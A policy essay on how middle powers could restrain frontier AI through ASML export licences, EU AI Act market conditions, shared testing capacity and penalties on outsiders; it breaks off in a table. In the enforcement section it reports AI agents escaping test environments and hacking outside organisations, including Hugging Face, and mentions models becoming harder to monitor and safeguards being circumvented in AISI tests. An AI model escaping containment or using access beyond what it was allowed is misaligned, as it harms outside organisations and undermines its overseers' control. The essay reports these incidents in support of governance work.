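Wafers then spend three or four months in a factory, most often one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips that Nvidia and others design. An AI processor needs a very fast supply of data, so a packaging plant mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers and install them in data centres. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

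The shares below are rounded industry estimates, mostly for 2024 and 2025, except for Epoch AI's figures on data centres.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands (ASML) | All |
| EUV mirrors and lasers | Germany (Zeiss, Trumpf) | All |
| EUV photoresist | Japan | Nine-tenths |
| Silicon wafers | Japan | Half |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | Nine-tenths |
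| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Four-fifths |
| Packaging AI chips | Taiwan | Most |
| Data centres, by compute | United States; China | 72%; 10% |

Middle powers dominate every step of the chip supply chain except the last. Once the chips are in an American data centre, a supplier has very little control over what they are used to train. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips as they are made than to find those already sold, which is another reason to act early in the chain.

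### What a Dutch licence refusal would stop

If the Dutch government refused ASML's licence applications for all countries outside the EU, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could not get new EUV machines from any supplier. Intel's factory in Ireland could still receive them, because goods of this kind generally move freely within the EU.

The refusal would have a larger effect if it also covered spare parts, software updates and repairs. The best evidence concerns the DUV machines ASML has sold to China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines, but does not attribute the estimate to anyone. EUV machines are more complicated and might deteriorate sooner. But TSMC has its own experienced engineers and could stock up on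 parts if it had warning.

A refusal to supply chipmakers would not switch off the machines they already have. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Disabling the machines of a customer that had broken no contract would be close to sabotage, and chipmakers would stop trusting ASML. A refusal would also not affect chips already sold, so American companies could continue to train models on the ones they have.

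### How soon compute growth would slow

ASML sold 42 EUV machines in 2021, 40 in 2022, 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, according to its annual reports. Its total across all years was roughly 300 by the end of 2025, though some of the earliest machines may no longer be in use. If chipmakers have 300 working machines and ASML would normally add 50 a year, a halt in deliveries would leave them with 14% fewer machines after one year than they would otherwise have had, 25% fewer after two and 33% fewer after three.

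AI developers would notice the shortage even later. Chipmakers need months to install a new machine and several more to produce finished wafers with it, and the chips must then be packaged, built into servers and installed. A missed January delivery would probably not affect any training run until about the following January.

Chipmakers could also protect AI developers by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. For instance, if AI chips took up a fifth of EUV capacity, giving them two-fifths would double their output without any new machines. Better designs would also get more computing from each wafer. A refusal limited to new machines might therefore take two to four years to slow frontier compute noticeably. If it also covered parts, software and repairs, one to two years seems more likely. These rough estimates depend on information that chipmakers mostly keep private, such as their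 stocks of spare parts and the share of EUV capacity that AI chips use.

Withholding products further down the supply chain would work much faster. If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory, packaging plants would run short within months. If Taiwan stopped exporting AI chips, new data centres would be affected almost immediately. But these two governments would find it hardest to defy Washington because they rely on it for their security. The Netherlands is also an American ally, but it has the rest of the EU and NATO around it, which gives it somewhat more room to act. Withholding its chip equipment would take longer to have an effect.

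### Dutch export controls since 2019

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports several times, each time after American pressure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says that in 2019 the government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, which opposes further legislation, adds that the machine contained too little American content for Washington to stop the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised it with Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment before they let the licence lapse.

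In 2023 the Dutch government extended its licensing to the most advanced DUV machines. That October the United States went further and restricted two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report that draws on Reuters, describes what followed. Dutch members of parliament asked their government what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models and used the American wording for its own rules. This restored its formal authority over the exports but changed the policy little.

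Chinese chipmakers used the years between these steps to stock up on equipment. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory companies CXMT and YMTC have stored enough machines for three years of expansion.

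A conditional agreement would have the same problem, because its members would announce the trade restrictions long before they began. As the coalition approached its trigger, American and Taiwanese companies could hoard spare parts and finished AI chips, though they could not easily hoard EUV machines, since ASML makes only about 50 a year and has buyers for all of them.

In 2026 the Dutch government openly resisted the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would give allies 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) explains that if diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on foreign manufacturers itself. These would cover a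 wider range of DUV machines, as well as repairs, software updates and technical support for machines already at designated Chinese factories.

The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable", and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping it. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

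The Dutch objection was partly financial. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025, and its chief financial officer said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. Controls on every destination outside the EU would put most of its remaining sales at risk too. The Dutch record is therefore only weak evidence that the Netherlands would join a restraint coalition. The government can stop a sale for security reasons, but it has usually done so with US backing.

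### How American law reaches Dutch machines

The United States can claim authority over a foreign machine in two ways. The first applies when controlled American components make up more than a set share of the machine's value, often 25%. Exporting the machine to certain countries then requires an American licence. In 2023 the United States lowered that share to zero for some lithography machines bound for China, which brought the 1970i and 1980i under its controls.

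The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can apply to an item made entirely abroad, even one with no American parts, if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from such technology. The United States used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and later extended it to chipmaking equipment. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. The MATCH Act would in effect end that exemption for allies that did not follow American policy closely enough.

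The rule can stop ASML from shipping a machine but cannot force it to ship one, so the Netherlands could be stricter than the United States without breaking American export law, but would find it hard to be more lenient. A coalition that wants both great powers to accept limits could therefore threaten to withhold machines from China and the United States, but it couldn't credibly offer China machines as a reward for joining, because Washington could block the sale.

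If the Netherlands refused to supply American chipmakers, the United States could also stop Cymer from exporting light-source parts, which would leave ASML unable to build EUV machines for anyone. American factories would lose access to new machines too, so this would make sense only as a threat or as part of an attempt to move production to the United States. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed middle-power effort to build independent AI could lead Washington to threaten restrictions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security relationships. A refusal aimed at American AI developers would give Washington a much stronger reason to do all of these.

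### Pax Silica

The United States has organised many of the same supplier states into Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. They included the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes that Canada is not a member. On either count, the initiative includes all the main chip-industry suppliers outside China.

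The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the US chip pact in Washington on 23 June and lobbied against the MATCH Act during the same visit, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). He said that membership would strengthen his country's trading position, but joining did not settle the dispute over ASML.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets no targets, deadlines or penalties. Its signatories express support for joint investment, secure infrastructure and cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. It does not mention limits on AI development. On 15 November, ten participants signed the more specific San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. This second declaration treats the equipment needed to make AI chips as a sensitive technology, calls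 protecting such technologies a "shared endeavor" and proposes five working groups. Japan, South Korea and Britain signed it, but the Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not.

The Pax Silica texts don't legally prevent the Netherlands from attaching safety conditions to its exports, but the initiative has a very different purpose. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, has presented it as part of a plan to win the AI race, in remarks on the Hudson Institute's website. In June, 35 countries signed a companion statement that, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), commits them to pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation. At least eight of the 20 countries whose leaders asked in September for compulsory testing of frontier AI are also in Pax Silica, including the Netherlands, Germany and Singapore.

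Washington may not let states belong to both Pax Silica and a coalition that withholds chip equipment. Brookings describes a draft letter, which Reuters reported in August, in which the State Department tells recipients that signing Pax Silica rules out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined. Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. The same wording could easily apply to a group that restricted chip equipment for American factories.

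### Controls on China alone, or on everyone

Every significant Dutch control so far has targeted China, and these controls have had some effect. Without EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes AI processors by exposing each wafer several times on DUV machines. Hindustan Times reports industry estimates that only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, and quotes an analyst at the broker Bernstein who thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. But seven years after the first refusal, SMIC still makes AI chips for Huawei, and CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of memory without EUV.

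Controls on China alone could serve restraint if they gave American developers enough of a lead to slow down safely. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on testing without losing its position, but one two weeks ahead probably can't. But nothing obliges a leading developer to use its lead that way, and Helberg's account of Pax Silica suggests that the US government would rather use the lead to sell more American AI. Chinese leaders would also have good reason to see any restraint agreement based on such controls as an attempt to hold their country back, which would make them less likely to sign it.

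Applying the controls to American developers would be far harder. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, so a Dutch licence could not easily regulate OpenAI, Anthropic or Google directly. The Netherlands would have to restrict sales to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the companies most able to supply American AI developers with chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to accept the restriction or at least not retaliate. Germany and Japan would also have to agree not to help build a replacement for ASML. The three chipmakers also make chips for cars, phones and hospitals, so the restriction would need some way to distinguish AI chips from the rest.

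A rule with the same conditions for every destination would be easier to defend. The Netherlands could tell both the United States and China that it was regulating a dangerous use of its machines, not taking sides. The rule would still affect the two countries very differently at first, because China already cannot buy EUV machines and the United States depends on them.

### How a conditional licence might work

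The Netherlands could attach conditions to export licences instead of refusing them. If TSMC ordered ten EUV machines for its factory in Arizona, the Dutch government could approve the sale on condition that TSMC sell AI chips above a stated performance only for use in registered data centres. The operators of those data centres would have to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it starts, and let outside experts test the resulting model before its release.

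If the condition covered only the ten new machines, TSMC could use them for phone chips and make AI chips for unregistered data centres on its older machines. The condition would therefore have to cover all of TSMC's advanced AI chips, in Taiwan as well as Arizona. TSMC knows which company ordered each chip, but not necessarily which data centre will end up with it. Nvidia and other chip designers would have to accept the condition in their contracts with TSMC and pass it on to their customers.

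To check compliance, inspectors could have packaging plants report how many AI chips they had finished and compare the total with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since each type of AI processor uses a fixed number of memory stacks. If SK Hynix and Samsung had delivered enough memory for a million processors but the plants reported 800,000, someone would have to account for the difference. Other inspectors would visit the registered data centres and examine their records of training runs. An independent technical panel would then decide whether anyone had broken the rules, so Dutch officials would not have to judge the safety of American models themselves.

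The Netherlands could not take the machines back after delivery, so it would need to make the licence for parts, software and repairs renewable, perhaps every twelve months. If a data centre refused an inspection or a developer released an untested model, the company responsible would have 60 days to correct the breach. If it did not, the Dutch government would first withhold new machines from TSMC and let the servicing licence lapse only if the breach continued. The condition would end if the United States adopted equivalent testing rules.

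Even with these stages, the penalty would fall on the wrong company. If OpenAI released an untested model, TSMC might lose repairs for machines that also make phone chips for Apple. That would give TSMC a strong reason to stop supplying OpenAI, as intended, but it could only do so through Nvidia and the data centre operators. The US government could also forbid American companies to give foreign inspectors any information. China might then apply similar pressure. In 2025 it halted exports of Nexperia's chips after the Dutch government intervened in that company. Under decrees it issued in 2026, it can also severely punish a foreign company that backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions.

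The arrangement would be easier to set up for lighter restraints. American developers might accept testing before release to avoid a disruption in chip supplies, particularly if they already did most of it voluntarily. They would be much less likely to accept a halt, and demanding one would give the US government more reason to pay for a replacement for ASML.

### Substitutes, and what a delay is worth

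Critics of chokepoint strategies argue that the great powers would build substitutes, and that the middle powers would then lose their leverage and their customers. China has already started building them. Hindustan Times cites Bernstein's estimate that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

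China has made less progress on making usable machines in volume. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng* puts Chinese production of DUV machines at only about five a year, without giving a source, compared with the 343 China has bought from ASML. ASML's history suggests that a prototype is a long way from a product. It shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until around 2019. China would probably need less time, since it knows the design works and can hire people who have built it. Chinese engineers might also have ASML machines to take apart. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary told ASML of fears that one of its best machines had reached China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

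The United States starts from a stronger position. It already has Cymer, several of the world's largest chip-equipment makers and close relations with German and Japanese suppliers. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, raised $100 million in 2025 to develop X-ray lithography, but had not shown by then that it could make chips in volume. Another American start-up, xLight, has government support to develop a more powerful light source, which it hopes to supply for ASML's EUV machines, so it would not replace ASML. No American company currently offers a complete EUV machine, and the mirrors would be especially hard to copy. But a government that felt threatened could spend far more than private investors have, or press ASML to move production to the United States.

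Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Barnett says that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks that no country outside the United States and China could realistically secure the whole AI supply chain, which leaves open whether those two could. Five to ten years seems a reasonable estimate for the United States to develop a working alternative to ASML, but AI systems that speed up engineering could shorten that considerably.

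John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, argues that China will try to replace ASML whatever the Netherlands does. If he is right, further restrictions would lose the Netherlands some sales to China but little long-term leverage over it. American companies, by contrast, can buy as many EUV machines as ASML can supply, so they have had less reason to fund a rival. A Dutch refusal to sell would give them a reason, and even a credible threat might be enough, so the coalition could probably use this leverage against Washington only once.

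Supporters of restraint can reply that a delay of a few years may be all they need. In the best case, a refusal might slow compute growth after one or two years, with a substitute still several years away. Governments could use that time to negotiate limits, train inspectors and learn more about how to control advanced AI, but they could easily waste it if they started without a draft agreement.

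The delay would also be less useful than it appears if AI research continued. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, after two years a developer with no additional compute could train a model that would originally have needed 9 to 3,600 times as much. Developers would still progress more slowly than with new chips, but they might cross a dangerous threshold with the chips they already owned. The coalition would therefore also need limits on research or on the use of existing data centres, which export licences cannot impose on a developer that needs nothing more from its suppliers.

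## Setting conditions on market access and offering independent testing

A developer that already has all the chips it needs still has to find customers, and many of them are in middle powers. Those states can set conditions on access to their markets, which is a familiar way to regulate foreign companies. For example, an Indian factory that makes medicines for the American market has to admit inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, even if the Indian government objects. If the factory refuses, the United States can block its products at the border.

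A coalition could do the same with AI. Suppose the EU, Japan and Brazil pass laws that set the same conditions for selling AI models, and an American company wants to sell a new model in all three markets. The company appoints a local representative whom the authorities can hold responsible. Sixty days before launch, it gives an approved laboratory access to test the model, and an independent auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety procedures. A company that passes can sell the model in all three markets without repeating the process. If it launches without the test, each government can fine it and, if it persists, order it to stop selling. A company with no local assets might ignore the fine, but the governments could order cloud providers, app stores and banks on their territory to stop dealing with it.

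Few middle powers could try this alone. At a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. LaForge and Orr's proposal of October 2026 would make tests and audits a condition of market access. It therefore relies on the combined markets of India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU. The governments would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety research institutes and set up a common system for reporting incidents, according to PYMNTS. LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents.

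These governments would still have to agree on who runs the tests and what counts as failing, and they start from very different laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety requirements for the largest models, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The EU has much stronger powers, and its AI Act is the best available evidence of how a condition on market access works in practice.

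### What the EU can demand

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) lists four duties for providers: keeping technical documentation, giving necessary information to businesses that build on the model, having a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publishing a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two, unless the model is among the most capable.

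Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test whether they can be made to misbehave, protect them against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These providers must address risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

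The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, and require providers to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts to examine them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text.

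The Act also bans some AI systems outright, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes one such ban, which took effect on 2 December. This exclusion was relatively easy because the banned use is simple to define and hardly any government would defend it. A dangerous general-purpose model would be much harder to exclude, since thousands of businesses might already rely on it.

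LaForge and Orr's proposal goes further than the AI Act, which does not make developers wait for official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers mostly evaluate their own models, although the Act's code of practice calls for outside evaluators in some cases. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute a developer has used.

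### Which developers signed the code

The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025.

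Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

Most of the leading American developers have therefore accepted written safety commitments that their own government does not require. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no US federal law obliges them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. This is good evidence that a market condition can work without the consent of the developers' home government. But several of these companies had published their own safety policies before the code existed, so it is unclear how much the EU changed their behaviour.

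### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests concerned missing summaries of training data. Others covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

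OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

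In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By late November, almost four months in, the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power and had announced no fine or finding against either company under these rules. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

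The European Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, which may partly explain the slow start. It also has political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

### What the market is worth to a developer

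The EU's bargaining power depends on how much a developer would lose by leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their revenue by country, so the estimate below assumes a developer that sells only AI and has $50 billion in annual revenue, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. It also assumes that the developer earns 15% of this in the EU, or 25% in the six markets that LaForge and Orr name. Finally, it assumes that half of the developer's revenue covers the cost of running models for customers, which it would save by leaving.

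| | EU alone | EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue (assumed) | 15% | 25% |
| Annual revenue at stake | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Annual earnings lost by leaving | $3.75 billion | $6.25 billion |
| One fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

These markets make up about 21% and 34% of world GDP outside China. The assumed shares are lower because American businesses probably spend more on AI relative to their size. For comparison, Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

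On these assumptions, leaving the EU would cost the developer two and a half times the maximum fine every year. This ratio is the same for developers of any size, because the fine and the lost earnings are both proportional to revenue. Exclusion is therefore a stronger threat than a fine. If a safety rule cost $2 billion a year to follow, a developer might prefer to pay a single fine of $1.5 billion, but it would probably follow the rule if breaking it meant losing $3.75 billion every year.

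Google is different because most of its revenue comes from advertising. If the Commission counted Alphabet's whole 2024 turnover of $350 billion, the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion. That could easily exceed what Google earns from AI in Europe.

Testing would cost a developer much less than leaving the market. If tests delayed two releases a year by a month each worldwide, and each delay cost a tenth of a month's revenue, the total would be about $0.8 billion a year, well below the $3.75 billion at stake in the EU alone. But a halt would threaten the growth that investors in AI companies are paying for, and a developer might well give up a quarter of its sales to avoid one.

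A larger coalition should be careful about adding fines together. If all six markets copied the EU's maximum, a developer that broke the common rule could owe $9 billion, more than the $6.25 billion it earns in those markets in a year, and might leave rather than pay. A single shared fine, backed by exclusion from all six markets, would avoid this.

The table may overstate the coalition's power when chips are scarce. A developer with more customers than it can serve would lose little by leaving Europe, because it could sell the same computing capacity elsewhere. The table probably understates the coalition's power over developers that sell to businesses. A multinational that wants one AI supplier for all its offices might drop a developer that could not serve its European staff.

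Excluding a developer would also hurt the coalition, because its hospitals, banks and programmers would lose a tool they use every day. Developers know this and may doubt that governments would carry out the threat. The threat is more believable if customers can easily switch to another model. Brookings recommends that middle powers preserve a choice of models and the ability to move work between suppliers, through joint efforts that "remain modest". The United States can also cut off foreign users, as it briefly did in June 2026.

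Chinese developers have less to lose from losing access to the EU market because they earn most of their money at home. Several also publish their models for anyone to download. The EU can fine such a company or stop it from selling a paid service, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Whether companies change a product everywhere

When the EU regulates a product, companies sometimes follow its rules worldwide because a single version is cheaper to make. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, switched new iPhones to the EU's standard charging port worldwide in 2023, more than a year before the EU deadline.

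But companies often limit a change to the place that requires it. When EU competition law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, Apple did so only in the EU. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It reopened the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

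Some companies hold a product back instead. In 2024 Meta released models that could process images, but their licence excluded companies based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Two companies can also respond to the same law in opposite ways. After a 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to pay news publishers, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

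These cases suggest that a company changes a product worldwide when making separate versions would be expensive. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers usually sell the same one everywhere. If European testers found that a model helped users make a biological weapon, and the developer retrained it, users in every country would benefit. Filters, age checks and privacy settings are cheap to vary by country, so rules on these would probably change little outside the coalition.

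Developers can also easily vary release dates by market. A developer could launch in the United States in March and in the EU in May, after passing the test. Europeans would wait two months for the product but would still be exposed to its dangers, since somebody in Texas could use the untested model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The coalition could close this gap by excluding from its market any developer that released an untested model anywhere. That rule would protect everyone better, but it would amount to regulating sales inside the United States, and Washington would be much more likely to retaliate.

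### Models that never go on sale

Market conditions work best on products that companies sell, but some of the most dangerous models may never leave the laboratory. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, the model with the broadest confirmed role was one that OpenAI used only for internal research.

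The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He called it a stretch to say that a maker has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development. A Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

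Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that their in-house models fall outside the Act. The Act's preamble gives her some support, since it suggests that a model used purely inside a company is exempt from the duties only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If a developer used an internal model to write most of the code for the model it sells, a court might well find that use essential. No court has yet decided the question.

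Even if the Commission is right about escapes, it could act only after the harm had begun. A developer could finish a powerful model in January, use it for a year to design an even better one, and sell only an older, weaker model. European testers would examine the older model and learn very little about the one used for research. This matters most if AI begins to build better AI with little human involvement. British prime minister Andy Burnham said that prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

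A coalition could respond by attaching its condition to the company instead of the product. Any developer that wanted to sell in the joint market would have to let inspectors test its most capable model, even if it never planned to release that model. As before, the developer could refuse and leave the market. It would probably resist this condition much harder, though, because its unreleased models are among its most valuable secrets. Inspectors would also need a way to discover undeclared models. Records of compute use would help, as would employees willing to report violations. The AI Office has already opened a confidential channel for such reports.

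### Testing capacity as something to trade

A compulsory test is of little use unless someone can carry it out well. In the first half of 2026, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself.

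Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is probably the most experienced government body for testing frontier AI, but British law does not oblige developers to cooperate with it. AISI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whether it can act on its own for long periods, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried. This took more than seven hours for one model, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

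Two estimates put AISI's budget at about six to eight times that of its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts the American body's budget at about $10 million a year, or about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Delo gives $15 million for the American body and nearly $90 million for AISI. The British government has since announced another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but AISI will receive only part of it because the money also covers protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

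AISI's testing depends on what developers choose to show it. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it examine some models before release, but in 2025 *Time* reported that Google had given it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. The EU also relied on developers' cooperation before its powers took effect. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had met with officials several times without discussing access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

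On 30 November 2026 Burnham said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the offer alongside his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. The announcement did not specify which countries could use AISI, who would pay or whether those countries would see its full results. Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a law requiring either.

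The offer would be especially valuable to smaller states. Norway or Kenya could accept AISI's results and save the cost of building its own laboratory, which would have to compete with AI companies for specialists. Developers would benefit too if they could take one test instead of twenty. In return, Britain would gain influence over what counts as a safe model, because states that relied on its tests would probably adopt its standards.

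The EU and Britain could offer each other even more, since the EU has a legal right of access to models and Britain has more experience in testing them. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. AISI's staff have the necessary skills, though the Commission would have to decide whether employees of a foreign government count as independent. A formal agreement could also let AISI see models that a developer had declined to share with it.

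Such an arrangement could damage AISI's relationships with developers, which make it useful now. Developers currently risk little by giving AISI early access, because it cannot keep their products off the market. If its findings could lead to a ban in the EU, a developer might share only what the law required and send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. AISI could use separate teams for voluntary and compulsory tests, but developers would have to trust that the teams did not share information.

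## Penalties on outsiders and the case that great powers would then join

Withholding chips and setting market conditions mostly pressure companies. A government determined to reach superintelligence first could compensate its developers for lost customers and pay for a second chip industry. The agreement Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 therefore targets governments. Its members would penalise a country more heavily as that country's developers neared superintelligence, hoping that the United States and China would eventually prefer to join.

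### What members would do to outsiders

Once the agreement passed its thresholds of 20% of world GDP and population, members would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software bound for non-member countries. The controls would probably cover chips, chipmaking machines and chip-design software.

Members would also restrict imports of AI services from outsiders. The restriction would depend on whether the developer's country had joined, so passing a safety test, as LaForge and Orr propose, would not be enough.

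The import limits would also hurt members. Countries other than the United States and China have only 18% of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI, or 10% according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If all of them joined and stopped buying American and Chinese services, nearly four-fifths of the world's people would have to share that compute.

If an outsider continued dangerous research, the penalties would grow. The proposal sets the order of the penalties below, but the events beside them are only examples of what might trigger each one.

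| Penalty | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Stronger export controls | A country refuses to admit inspectors |
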